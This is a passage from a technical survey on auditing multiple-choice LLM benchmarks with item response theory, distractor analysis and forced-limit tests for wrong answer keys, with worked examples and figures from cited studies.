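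Items that every solver passes or every solver fails have no usable curve. If all fail, raising the difficulty b always improves the fit slightly, and the data don't determine the discrimination a, so both values come from the prior assumptions. The item-rest correlation is also undefined because the item's results don't vary. This was the case for 22 of the 1,000 MMLU-Pro items.

Items that every model fails may still be useful for testing later models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that these items all receive effectively the same top difficulty, so the fit can't rank them until a stronger model solves some. The exact-answer questions in Humanity's Last Exam were all of this kind after screening, so their curves could be estimated only from later answers.

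### How many models a panel needs

For n independent solvers, the standard error of a correlation r is approximately (1 − r²)/√(n − 1). If r is 0.3, the standard error is 0.30 with 10 models and 0.09 with 114. An estimate of 0.3 from ten models is therefore compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.9. If a thousand items all had a true correlation of 0.3, nearly a fifth of them would show a negative correlation by chance in a panel of ten models, and a builder who removed those would be discarding good items. In a panel of 114, probably one or two at most would show a negative correlation.

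The formula assumes that the models are independent, but they rarely are. Many come from the same company, share training data, or are modified copies of one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a panel of 100 models consists of ten families of ten, and the deviations of models in the same family from the general pattern have a correlation of 0.5. The panel then provides about as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18 independent models, and the standard error for r = 0.3 rises from 0.09 to 0.22.

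The effective size of a real panel can be even smaller. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models included only 869 distinct ones, which came from 50 combinations of model family and size. When they split the panel into two random halves and fitted each separately, the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at 0.99. But both halves contained models from the same families, so the agreement doesn't show whether the estimates would hold for a new family.

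Leaving out all of one developer's models is a stricter test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports the results of doing this with an enlarged MMLU-Pro panel of 122 models. Without OpenAI's 21 models, or without the 27 in the Qwen family, the item-rest correlations still agreed almost perfectly (about 0.99) with those from the full panel. This is reassuring for MMLU-Pro, although most of the panel stayed the same each time.

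Truong and colleagues used models' response patterns to pick out suspicious items in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and varied the set of models they tested. As they added models and developers, more of the 50 most suspicious items turned out to be faulty. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. A company that tests a new benchmark on only half a dozen of its own models can learn which items are hard, but little about which ones separate strong models from weak ones.

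### The adversarial sets of 2021

Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) made an early large comparison of this kind for language models in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*. They fitted a three-parameter item response model to 29 English datasets, using 18 language models that predate ChatGPT, such as BERT and RoBERTa. They tested each language model at five stages of its training on a dataset, which made 90 solvers. Twelve of the 18 models were small relatives of RoBERTa, so the solvers were less varied than they appear.

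To find datasets that could still measure progress, they calculated the slope of each item's curve at the ability of the best model. A steep slope there means that a slightly better model would do noticeably better on the item. Four of the datasets came from some form of adversarial selection, and they fared very differently:

- HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a story, and its makers filtered it using BERT. It was among the three best datasets for separating models near the top.
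- ANLI asks whether one statement follows from another, and its writers tried to defeat a model. Most of its items were hard, but their discrimination was only moderate.
- ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions that two simple programs had failed. It too was hard, with moderate discrimination.
- WinoGrande asks solvers to fill a blank with the right noun phrase, and its makers also used adversarial filtering. It was difficult for all the models.

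Adversarial selection reliably produced hard questions in 2021, but it didn't reliably produce questions that separated strong models from weak ones. HellaSwag and WinoGrande differed in this respect even though both were built by filtering against models. Vania and colleagues didn't claim that the datasets that best separated models measured the intended skills, because they hadn't evaluated this.

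BoolQ is a set of true/false questions, most of which have the answer "true". The 20 hardest items all had the answer "false", while 19 of the 20 easiest had the answer "true". The 20 most discriminating items, those with the steepest curves, also all had the answer "false". Weak models that tended to answer "true" would produce this pattern, so the most discriminating items may have separated models partly by whether they had that tendency.

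All the models were right or all were wrong on about 4% of the items in the study. The share was roughly 16% in NewsQA, a reading test that all the models partly failed. Removing these items and refitting hardly changed the comparison between datasets. That result is less reassuring for a heavily screened adversarial set, because items that every model fails can make up much of the test.

### PSN-IRT and eleven newer benchmarks

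Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, repeated the exercise on 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses two neural networks. One estimates each model's ability, and the other estimates a, b, c and d for each item. The four-parameter formula turns these values into the probability of a correct answer, and training adjusts both networks to bring the probabilities closer to the observed answers. On answers held back from training, the method predicted 80% correctly, compared with 72% for a conventional maximum-likelihood fit of the same formula.

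The panel had 12 models, ranging from the weak Vicuna-7B to DeepSeek-V3, which was strong at the time. For these models, ARC-Challenge was the easiest of the 11 benchmarks and HellaSwag the second easiest. A few years earlier, one had been among the hardest sets and the other among the best at separating strong models. Building the tests adversarially evidently did not keep them hard as models improved.

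The study also shows that average discrimination can be a poor guide to how well a benchmark separates the strongest models. MATH had the highest average discrimination (a = 1.58), and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the lowest (a = 0.86). Yet at the ability of the best model, the average slope on GPQA Diamond was more than twice as steep as on MATH, where the curves had mostly levelled off. A benchmark builder who chose between the two by average a would have picked MATH, which left the best model less room to improve.

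Zhou and colleagues then tested different ways of choosing 1,000 items. They compared how each set ranked the strong models with a human-preference ranking from two public leaderboards, using *Kendall's τ*, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. Using all the items gave a τ of 0.24. The 1,000 items with the highest discrimination gave 0.38, and the strong models scored almost the same on them because those items separated strong models only from weak ones. The 1,000 items with the most Fisher information gave 0.90.

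The jump from 0.24 to 0.90 is large, but it comes from only seven models. Of the 21 pairs of models, the full set ordered 13 as people did, and the selected items ordered 20. These models were also among those used to fit the item parameters, so new models would make a better test. The curves for individual items are even less certain, because each item's four parameters were estimated from at most 12 right-or-wrong answers. The averages for a benchmark are therefore much more reliable than the numbers for a single question.

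*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) added uncertainty estimates to the method, using 70% of the data. When every estimated difficulty was treated as exact, 88% of the items carried almost no information about a model at the top of the ability range. Allowing for uncertainty in the difficulties reduced this to 6.5%. Many items that looked useless for the best models may therefore have had difficulties that couldn't be estimated well from the panel's results.

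By the same method, only 2 of the 66 pairs of models differed in ability with at least 95% probability. That count looks too low, because with 29,309 items, a gap of two percentage points in accuracy would be around five standard errors, and the models ranged from Vicuna-7B to DeepSeek-V3. The result probably reflects the approximation's wide uncertainty at least as much as any real similarity between the models. It still shows how much the claimed precision depends on the fitting method.

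### When θ measures resistance to tricks

All these fits estimate θ from the items under examination. The "ability" they estimate is whatever single quality best accounts for the pattern of right and wrong answers. If most of a test's difficulty comes from one kind of trick, that quality will be resistance to the trick. Items that use the trick will have steep curves, and a sound question on the intended subject may have a flat one. A builder who then deletes items with low discrimination would keep the trick items and could remove sound questions.

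Something similar can happen without an adversary. The bAbI collection includes a task on simple deduction. In one example, Emily is a wolf, wolves are afraid of mice, and the model must say what Emily is afraid of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* groups 1,000 of these items by which models succeeded on them. The three resulting groups match the correct answers almost perfectly. One contains the items with the answer "sheep", one nearly all those with "wolf", and one those with "mouse" or "cat". The models' results therefore differed partly because the models tended to name different animals. An item in the "wolf" group could have a steep curve even if it mainly measured how readily a model says "wolf".

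Choosing items by their statistics can't correct this, because those statistics are defined relative to θ, whatever θ measures. Paquin and Jain make the same objection to filtering MMLU by difficulty or discrimination, which removes uninformative items but doesn't show what the remaining items measure. An analyst needs an estimate of ability from another source.

In a hypothetical mathematics test of 20 items, most items switch from metres to feet in a subordinate clause. Item D uses this trick, and item E is a straightforward mathematics problem. Eight models, N1 to N8, have taken both this test and a separate, ordinary mathematics test.

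| Solver | Ordinary test | Other 18 adversarial items | Item D | Item E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 90% | 6 | wrong | right |
| N2 | 80% | 15 | right | right |
| N3 | 70% | 14 | right | right |
| N4 | 60% | 5 | wrong | right |
| N5 | 50% | 4 | wrong | wrong |
| N6 | 40% | 13 | right | wrong |
| N7 | 30% | 12 | right | wrong |
| N8 | 20% | 3 | wrong | wrong |

Judged by the other 18 adversarial items, D is a very good question, with a correlation of 0.97, and E is a mediocre one, at 0.22. Judged by the ordinary test, D's correlation is exactly zero and E's is 0.87. The solvers' answers to D and E are the same in both comparisons, and only the measure of ability differs. Eight solvers are too few for a real audit, but a larger panel with the same pattern of answers would show the same reversal.

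The analyst first fits the ordinary items and estimates each model's ability, θ, from them alone. Hofmann and colleagues use this step to place new models on an existing scale, with the item parameters held fixed. The analyst then holds the abilities fixed and fits discrimination, a, and difficulty, b, for each adversarial item, allowing a to be negative. In the example, D's curve is flat when plotted against ability estimated from the ordinary items.

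The two comparisons are more useful together than alone. If an item has a low correlation with both the outside scale and the rest of its own test, the cause may be guessing or a faulty question. D correlates with the other adversarial items but not with the outside scale, so the adversarial items must share something that the ordinary test lacks. That could be a trick, a habit of the setter, or a real skill such as careful reading, which would be a legitimate target if the builders said they were testing it.

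Scores based on item curves can carry over to other tests. Hofmann and colleagues checked this with pairs of benchmarks meant to measure the same capability, using 100 random items from one to predict a model's rank on the other. The average error was 16.9 places with accuracy and 10.6 with θ. However, one of the pairs was HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and the makers of both had filtered them against models, so their agreement could come partly from whatever the filtering left in both.

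An outside scale therefore has to be independent of the test it is used to check. Its items shouldn't come from the same setter or have been kept because models failed them, and they should have a different format where possible. Mandujano Reyes found that an internal check can be weak, because random subsets of 1,000 items reproduced the ranking from the full set with a τ of up to 0.997. Selecting items by Fisher information did no better, since almost any reasonable subset could recover a ranking that came from the same items and the same fit.

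The outside items must also measure the ability that the adversarial test claims to measure. A ranking by human preference may be a sensible reference for a general assistant but would be a poor one for number theory. The outside items' answer keys need checking, and the models shouldn't have seen the answers in training. If some models have memorised the outside items, their θ will be too high, and sound adversarial items that they fail will look reversed.

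Difficulty may be the hardest requirement to meet, because ordinary items are often too easy for the strongest models. In Zhou and colleagues' data, difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0 while the best models had abilities well above 3.0, and items that far below a model's ability provide almost no information about its exact position. Error in θ also weakens every correlation with it. If only 64% of the variation in the outside scores reflects real differences in ability, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.5 × √0.64 = 0.4. An outside scale needs enough difficult, checked questions to separate the top models, and the question writers must not judge a question by whether those models fail it.

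## Distractor analysis: what the wrong answers reveal

An item curve treats all wrong answers alike, but the distractor a solver picks in a multiple-choice item can help explain why it missed the correct answer. Examiners have long tabulated these choices. In the hypothetical table below, 90 models answer two items, F and G. The table divides the models into three groups of 30 by their scores on an outside test.

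| Option | F: strong | F: middle | F: weak | G: strong | G: middle | G: weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 24 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| Distractor 1 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 23 | 10 | 4 |
| Distractor 2 | 1 | 6 | 13 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Distractor 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

On item F, the first two distractors work as intended because they attract weak solvers more than strong ones. Nobody picked the third. An option like that adds no difficulty, and a solver that can rule it out guesses among three options instead of four. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) cites the usual guideline from education that each distractor should attract about 5% of examinees unless more than 90% of them answer correctly.

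That guideline needs care when applied to panels of models. A distractor that 5% of solvers would pick has a 54% chance of going unpicked by 12 independent models, and a 5% chance of going unpicked by 60. The guideline also suits items with few options, because nine distractors can each attract 5% of the panel only if at least 45% of the panel gets the item wrong.

On item G, right-or-wrong scoring would show only that the strong group did worse than the weak one. The table also shows that 23 of the 24 strong solvers that missed the key chose distractor 1. If they had been guessing, about eight would have chosen each distractor, so they probably had a common reason. As with item B, the key may be wrong, or distractor 1 may be a trap for knowledgeable solvers.

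The Monty Hall puzzle shows how such a trap can work. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the last door then wins two times in three. If an item instead says that the host opened another door at random and happened to reveal nothing, switching wins half the time. A solver that knows the original puzzle may answer two-thirds, while one that merely counts the two closed doors answers one-half and is marked correct.

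A table like this shows which wrong answers models choose, and people may choose different ones. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that large models predict correct answers well but are bad at predicting which wrong options people choose. The models also resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

### Bock's nominal response model

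Sorting solvers into groups is crude, and in 1972 the psychometrician R. Darrell Bock published a model that gives every option its own curve. A solver of ability θ picks option k with a probability proportional to exp(a_k θ + c_k), so that

P_k = exp(a_k θ + c_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j θ + c_j).

The intercept c_k sets how attractive the option is at θ = 0 (it is unrelated to the guessing limit c in the three-parameter model). The discrimination a_k sets how that attraction changes with ability. Only differences between options matter, because adding the same number to every a_k or every c_k leaves the probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore make each set of values sum to zero. With only two options, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model.

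Take an item with a key (a = 1, c = 0), a trap (a = 0.2, c = 0.4) and a weak option (a = −1.2, c = −0.4). The rounded shares of solvers choosing each are:

| Ability θ | Key | Trap | Weak option |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 12% | 87% |
| 0 | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| 2 | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% | 0% |

An option's share rises with ability wherever its a_k is above the average a of the options solvers choose at that ability. At θ = −2, most solvers choose the weak option and the average is about −1.0, so the trap's share rises. At θ = 2, most choose the key and the average is about 0.8, so the trap's share falls. The trap's share peaks just above θ = 0.

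This rise and fall is usually attributed to partial knowledge: solvers in the middle know enough to reject the weak option but not enough to reject the trap. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school science item whose answer is the Sun, and interprets the attraction of the distractor Saturn as a sign of partial knowledge. But a trick would produce the same curve if stronger models were better at spotting tricks. A leaked answer key would also produce it if the models at the top of the scale were the ones trained on it.

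Now suppose that the official key wrongly marks the trap as correct. The solvers choose as before, so the keyed answer draws 12%, 47% and 23% of them at the first three abilities. The supposed distractor, which is really the correct answer, draws 2%, 32% and 76%, and its share keeps rising. This rise is the pattern to look for in an audit. In Bock's model, the option with the largest a_k attracts nearly all solvers of very high ability, even when that option is a distractor and not the key.

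A rising distractor can also be a second defensible answer or a trap for the knowledgeable, as in the altered Monty Hall item. Adding stronger solvers may separate these cases. Very strong solvers should notice that the host chose at random and return to the keyed answer of one-half, while on an item with a wrong key they should keep rejecting the keyed answer. Bock's model can't represent such a return because the log odds between any two options are linear in θ. If the odds of choosing the key over a distractor fall in the middle of the scale, they must keep falling at the top. For suspicious items, an analyst should look at the raw choices of the strongest solvers as well as the fitted curves.

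### A nominal model for 189 language models

Fei and colleagues fitted LLM-NRM, an extended version of Bock's model, to 189 language models and 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. They used the probabilities that each model gave to all the options, which carry more detail than a single choice. The extension adds three terms for behaviour that has little to do with ability.

The first is *sharpness*, s, which describes how strongly a model favours the options it prefers. Doubling s turns a 60–30–10 split among three options into 78–20–2 without changing their order. The second is *position preference*, δ_k, which covers a model's liking for an option because it comes first or carries the letter C. The third is a guessing term. When an item is too hard for a model, its choices shift towards a fixed pattern of its own, ρ_k. Altogether, the probability of option k is proportional to

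exp[(1 − G) × s(a_k θ + c_k + δ_k) + G × ρ_k],

where the weight G lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the item's difficulty exceeds the model's ability.

Fei and colleagues compared the estimated abilities of 48 models with a public ranking based on people's votes between models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.92 for abilities from LLM-NRM and 0.87 for plain accuracy. It was only 0.83 for Bock's original model, or 0.77 when they fitted that model to the full probabilities. Recording wrong answers in more detail therefore reduced agreement with the public ranking until the model allowed for sharpness, position and guessing.

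Knowing which option a model chose gave on average 101% more Fisher information per item than knowing only whether the model was right. That average covers the whole range of ability, and the gain can be much smaller at the top. In the three-option example, knowing which wrong answer a solver chose adds 87% at θ = 0 but only 9% at θ = 2, where nearly every solver that errs picks the trap. Recording wrong answers may therefore add little to a benchmark meant to separate the strongest models.

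Fei and colleagues also estimated ability from wrong answers alone. They fitted the items on some of the models, then placed the remaining models on the scale using only the distractors those models chose. The resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.943 with the order from the full data, while right-or-wrong scores gave 0.979. The 0.943 is high, but the panel is easy to rank because it runs from a model with 70 million parameters to current open-weight systems. Both figures also measure agreement with LLM-NRM's own estimate from the full data, so they don't show that its θ is the intended ability.

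All these results come from models answering without step-by-step reasoning. Fei and colleagues turned it off and read the probabilities of the option letters at the first token, the first unit of text in the reply. Current models usually reason before they answer, and a few lines of working may lead them to reject a distractor they would have chosen at first. Some commercial services also report only the 20 most likely tokens, and the researchers assigned zero probability to any option missing from that list.

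An informative distractor may still belong to a bad item. In Bock's model, the information in the full choice equals the variance of a_k among the options chosen at a given θ, so it doesn't depend on which option is keyed as correct. The three-option item has total information of 0.62 at θ = 0 whether its key is right or wrong. Right-or-wrong scoring captures 0.33 of this with the right key but less than 0.002 with the wrong key, so a wrong key makes the distractors look more informative. Fei and colleagues found that newer benchmarks tend to have more distractors that are the most popular choice at some level of ability. Either good traps or more errors in the keys would produce that trend.

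The position of the options needs a separate check. *ABCD* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro many models scored highest with the options in their published order, and that even small changes in the answer's position lowered their scores substantially. It attributes this to position preference, though memory of the published items could have a similar effect. In either case, an analyst can present each item several times with the options in different orders and count choices both by letter and by content. A distractor that models keep choosing wherever it appears has tempting wording, but if they keep choosing the same letter whatever option it labels, the distractor itself has little to do with the choice.

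### Answering without the question

The options alone can also reveal the correct answer. The standard test for this is to show a solver the options without the question and check whether it still beats chance.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks. All scored well above chance when shown only the answer options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% this way on ARC, a benchmark of school science questions. The usual penalty for guessing wouldn't remove this advantage. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer on four-option items reduces the expected score from blind guessing to zero, but it would only lower GPT-5's 55.7% to about 41%.

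Balepur and colleagues disagree with the many researchers who treat a model's success at answering from the options alone as evidence that the model cheats or the benchmark is broken. They base this on the reasoning the models wrote out. Some of it was shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When models guessed the question on ARC and then answered correctly, their guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered incorrectly. A student who can reconstruct a question from its options and then answer it probably knows the subject.

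This defence depends on whether the written reasoning reflects how the models chose their answers. The reasoning passed three standard checks. In one, GPT-5 predicted a model's answer from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. Models might also have remembered questions from training rather than inferred them, although none of the reconstructed questions matched the original word for word.

A more practical test is to compare scores with and without the question shown. The gap was wide on ARC and MMLU, so the options alone can't explain the scores with the question shown. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini and two other models scored about the same either way when they answered without reasoning, so their scores may have come largely from the options. The gap was wider when the models used reasoning.

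Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could see the options while reasoning than when they had to produce an answer without them. Lucky guesses explain only part of this gap. Picking the option nearest to the model's own wrong answer accounted for about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model succeeded only with the options in view. Trying each option in an equation is a legitimate way to solve it, but it is easier than finding the solution without them.

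In a quarter of the four-option items in the same study, Raman and colleagues replaced the correct answer with a statement that no other option was correct. In the rest, this statement replaced a distractor. When the question was hidden, reasoning models chose the statement 56% of the time. Their written reasoning suggested that they were often relying on test-wiseness, suspecting a trick question and thinking of "none of the above" as the usual answer to one.

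Removing the options avoids these problems. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) has models answer in their own words and uses another model to compare each reply with the reference answer. On MMLU-Pro and a set of graduate science questions, this method agreed with human graders more closely than multiple choice did, and it significantly changed the ranks of several models. The method still depends on a correct reference answer.

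### BenchMarker and probability audits

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction between shallow and reasonable guessing into a toolkit that audits multiple-choice benchmarks. The toolkit uses language models as judges to look for copies of an item online, shortcuts in the options, and breaches of 19 item-writing rules from education. To find shortcuts, it has three models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It reports a shortcut only if they choose the correct answer and their guess doesn't match the real question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%.

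The judges are useful but make mistakes. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 82% of shortcut decisions. On writing errors in AI benchmarks, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also reached 82% agreement, compared with 74% for labeling every item sound. On exams written by educators, it reached 86%, below the 93% for labeling every item sound, though that policy would find no errors. A benchmark builder can use these judges to choose items for people to review, but shouldn't delete items based on the judges' decisions alone.

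In an audit of 12 benchmarks, removing items with shortcuts left the order of ten models unchanged. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved some models by up to two places, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first. Models also scored lower on the badly written items (75%) than on the others (83%). For these benchmarks, unclear wording and implausible or doubly correct options seem to have distorted the comparison more than clues in the options did.

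Song and Park use a model's probabilities, rather than a judge, to look for weak distractors. They set aside the model's top choice and measure how evenly the model divides the remaining probability among the other options, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the top choice has 60% and the others have 20%, 10% and 10%, the measure is 0.95, because several options are plausible alternatives. If the others have 38%, 1% and 1%, it falls to 0.21, because only one option is a plausible alternative.

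Different models gave broadly similar results on the measure for whole benchmarks, but their values for individual items were almost uncorrelated. An item may have evenly matched distractors for one model and a single strong distractor for another, so the measure can't identify which distractors are weak in general.

Their second method replaces every distractor with the name of a city, which should make the answer obvious. Accuracy rose to between 98.5% and 99.7% on four benchmarks. Of the 30 items that models still got wrong, 21 failed because of the replacement itself, for example when a question asked which option was *not* something and every city qualified. The other nine deserved a closer look. On 373 MMLU items that experts had already checked, the method flagged two items, both faulty, but missed seven other faulty ones.

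Song and Park also hid all the text of each question but left the options. Three small open models still averaged 58% on HellaSwag, compared with 73% when they could read the story. Adversarial filtering against one model evidently left clues that later models can use to tell HellaSwag's model-written wrong endings from the true ones.

### Distractors written by models

MMLU-Pro is the best-known benchmark made harder partly by model-written distractors. Its makers removed questions that were easy for most models and used a language model to raise the number of options from four to as many as ten. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) counts 12,032 questions in the benchmark, about 83% of them with ten options. The ten models in the BenchMarker study averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro.

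Some of this drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. If a model knows 72% of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores 79% with four options and 75% with ten. Faulty distractors may account for more of the drop. BenchMarker's judges found implausible distractors in 17% of MMLU-Pro items, up from 7% in MMLU, and more than one correct option in 22%, up from 10%. One item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer key says "zero", but a model added the distractor "does not change", which means the same thing. If the 12-point increase in items with multiple correct options is real and solvers split evenly between two correct options, it would lower scores by up to six points without testing any more knowledge.

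Harder distractors didn't reliably remove clues either. Raman and colleagues compared how well models scored on MMLU and MMLU-Pro from the options alone. They rescaled accuracy A with k options to (kA − 1)/(k − 1), so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. A rescaled score of 0.1 means 32.5% accuracy with four options or 19% with ten. Most models scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but two Mistral models scored higher. Reasoning models also scored higher from MMLU-Pro's options alone than other models did from MMLU's.

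In *D-GEN*, Byun and Choi (2025) trained a Llama model to write distractors and used its output to replace all the distractors in MMLU. They tested 21 models, each with and without worked examples in the prompt. The old and new versions ranked these 42 configurations almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, though accuracy was about five points lower on average with the new distractors. Three larger models were about as uncertain over the new options as over the old ones.

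This is good evidence that generated distractors can preserve a broad ranking. But the 21 models scored from near chance to almost 80%, and even a test with many faults can correctly rank models that far apart. Neither check would show why accuracy fell. A second correct answer lowers the score of every knowledgeable solver, so it may not change the ranking, and it raises uncertainty just as a good distractor does.

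Byun and Choi's human ratings were more revealing. On a separate set of tasks, raters scored from 1 to 5 how clearly wrong each distractor was. Distractors averaged 5.0 in mathematics and 3.76 in commonsense reasoning. One commonsense question asks for a plausible effect of a student forgetting to do her assignment. The keyed answer is that she made up an excuse, but two of the generated distractors, that she didn't turn in her homework and that she got in trouble, are also plausible effects.

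Model-written options can also contain statistical clues, which vary with the setter. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested a rule that ignores the question and picks the option whose subject is most prominent in Wikipedia. With the original distractors, the rule beat chance by 1 to 9 percentage points across four question sets. With distractors from Alibaba's Qwen models, it gained up to 14 points. With those from OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma, it did about as well as chance or worse. A solver that followed this rule could therefore benefit on one setter's items but not on another's, though a model may not use the clue.

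A builder can find out what new distractors contribute by running the same questions four ways: without options, with the old options, with the new options, and with the new options but no question. The builder should record every choice and measure the solvers' ability with a separate test.

| Result with the new distractors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Weak solvers lose the most, and options-only scores stay near chance | The distractors add difficulty of the intended kind |
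| Strong solvers move from the key to one new distractor | It is also correct, or it traps solvers that know more |
| Options-only scores rise further above chance | The distractors contain clues to the key |
| Almost nobody picks them | They are padding |

These results can occur together, since a list of nine distractors may contain a good one, a second right answer and several that nobody would choose. Repairs should therefore target individual options. One item from the study of written reasoning asked which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the options, chose the car engine because the other three belonged in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues removed this clue by replacing the engine with a gas stove, and the model then chose the glass bottle.

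The run without options helps find the most serious errors. If a solver first gives the keyed answer but then picks a new distractor when it sees the list, a person should compare the two options. For example, a solver that correctly says the atomic number stays the same would be marked wrong on the MMLU-Pro item if it chose "does not change" over "zero".

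## Telling a hard question from a faulty one

A hard item and an item with a wrong answer key can have the same accuracy. The table below shows hypothetical results for 90 models answering two four-option items. The models are grouped by ability, as estimated from a separate test, into three groups of 30.

| Ability θ | Hard item, correct key | Item with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 7 of 30 match the key | 20 of 30 match the key |
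| 0 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 1.5 | 21 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| All models | 40% | 40% |

The curve for the hard item rises with ability. The two weaker groups do about as well as random guessing, and most of the strongest group find the answer. The curve for the other item falls, as with item B in the earlier six-model example, because weak models match the key and strong ones give a different answer.

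The upper limit d in the four-parameter model distinguishes hard questions from faulty ones. It is the chance that an extremely able solver's answer matches the answer key, so it should be near 1 for a sound question, however hard, and near 0 if able solvers reject the key's answer.

### The forced-limit test

Sander Land and Daniel Bikel, of the AI company Writer, built a test on this idea in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They ran 114 models from 2023 to 2026 on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three of these are factual multiple-choice tests: GPQA Diamond and versions of GSM8K and MATH. The other four are preference benchmarks, in which an item shows a prompt with two or more replies and the key names the better reply. The procedure had four steps:

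1. They dropped 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, and 137 on which the most common answer was invalid or tied. This left 19,164.
2. They estimated each model's ability from the 16,300 items whose item-rest correlation exceeded 0.2, so that suspicious items wouldn't shape the scale.
3. They held the abilities fixed and fitted each of the 19,164 items twice, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0.
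4. They subtracted one fit from the other: Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1), where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model.

Both fits require a positive a. With d = 1, the curve rises from c towards 1. With d = 0, the formula becomes P = c / (1 + exp(a(θ − b))), which falls from c towards 0. A positive Δℓ therefore means the falling curve fits the answers better.

For the hard item in the table, the best rising curve has an average log-likelihood of −0.578. The best falling curve is a flat line at 40%, with an average of −0.673, so Δℓ is −0.095. For the item with the wrong key, the best falling curve has an average of −0.549 and the best rising curve is again the flat line, with −0.673, so Δℓ is +0.124. If 90 models answered independently, their answers would be about 70,000 times as likely under the falling curve as under the rising one. Real models share mistakes, so the evidence would be weaker.

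Fitting d for each item and looking for low values would be simpler, but it would leave many items nearly tied, since 12,357 had a fitted d above 0.999 and 151 had one below 0.001. The search can also settle on a poor solution. One item with a wrong answer key had a fitted d of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, although its Δℓ was positive.

Land and Bikel compared the methods by the share of wrong keys among the items that each ranked as most suspicious:

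| Ranking method | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced limits (Δℓ) | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Ten strongest models disagree with the key | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Classifier trained on a, b, c and d | 93.0% | 90.0% |
| Low item-rest correlation | 98.0% | 88.0% |
| Low fitted d | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| All models disagree with the key | 80.0% | 73.5% |
| Low a in the two-parameter model | 95.0% | 72.5% |

The forced-limit test did best, but counting how many of the ten strongest models reject the key came within 3.5 points of it, or seven items in 200. A builder who doesn't want to fit curves could get most of the benefit from that count.

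### Who decided that a key was wrong

The 95% depends on reference labels from GPT-5.4. For each item, it read up to three arguments from strong models for the key and up to three for the leading alternative, then labeled the key correct, wrong or a matter of taste. The figures in the table exclude items labeled a matter of taste. Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 detected many faults accurately but sometimes labeled a key correct when the item had no single best answer.

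They treated every GPQA item as correct because non-experts couldn't judge the questions. Six GPQA items had a positive Δℓ, and only one reached the top 200, so this choice barely affected the 95%. LabIndex, a website that summarises benchmarks, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of GPQA Diamond may be invalid, so some of the six may be real errors.

A deeper problem is that the test looks for answer keys that strong models reject, and GPT-5.4 is a strong model. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel left the ranking almost unchanged, but other strong models may share its errors. Judges also differ in strictness. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of human preference labels in which Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors. At least two of three models agreed on 118 of them, and all three agreed on only 38.

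Judges that consult outside sources may confirm far fewer errors. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, flagged cybersecurity questions when most of a panel of ten models disagreed with the answer key. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of these questions. It found 24% of the keys wrong and 65% correct, and couldn't settle the rest. The difference from 95% is partly due to the smaller panel and to checking nearly all the flagged questions instead of the top of a ranked list. But cybersecurity facts also change, and most models can be wrong about the same ones.

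The forced-limit test also misses many faults. GPT-5.4 labeled 81% of the 874 items the test flagged (those with a positive Δℓ) as having a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other 18,290. By these labels, the test caught about 700 faulty items and missed about 550.

### Three recurring causes

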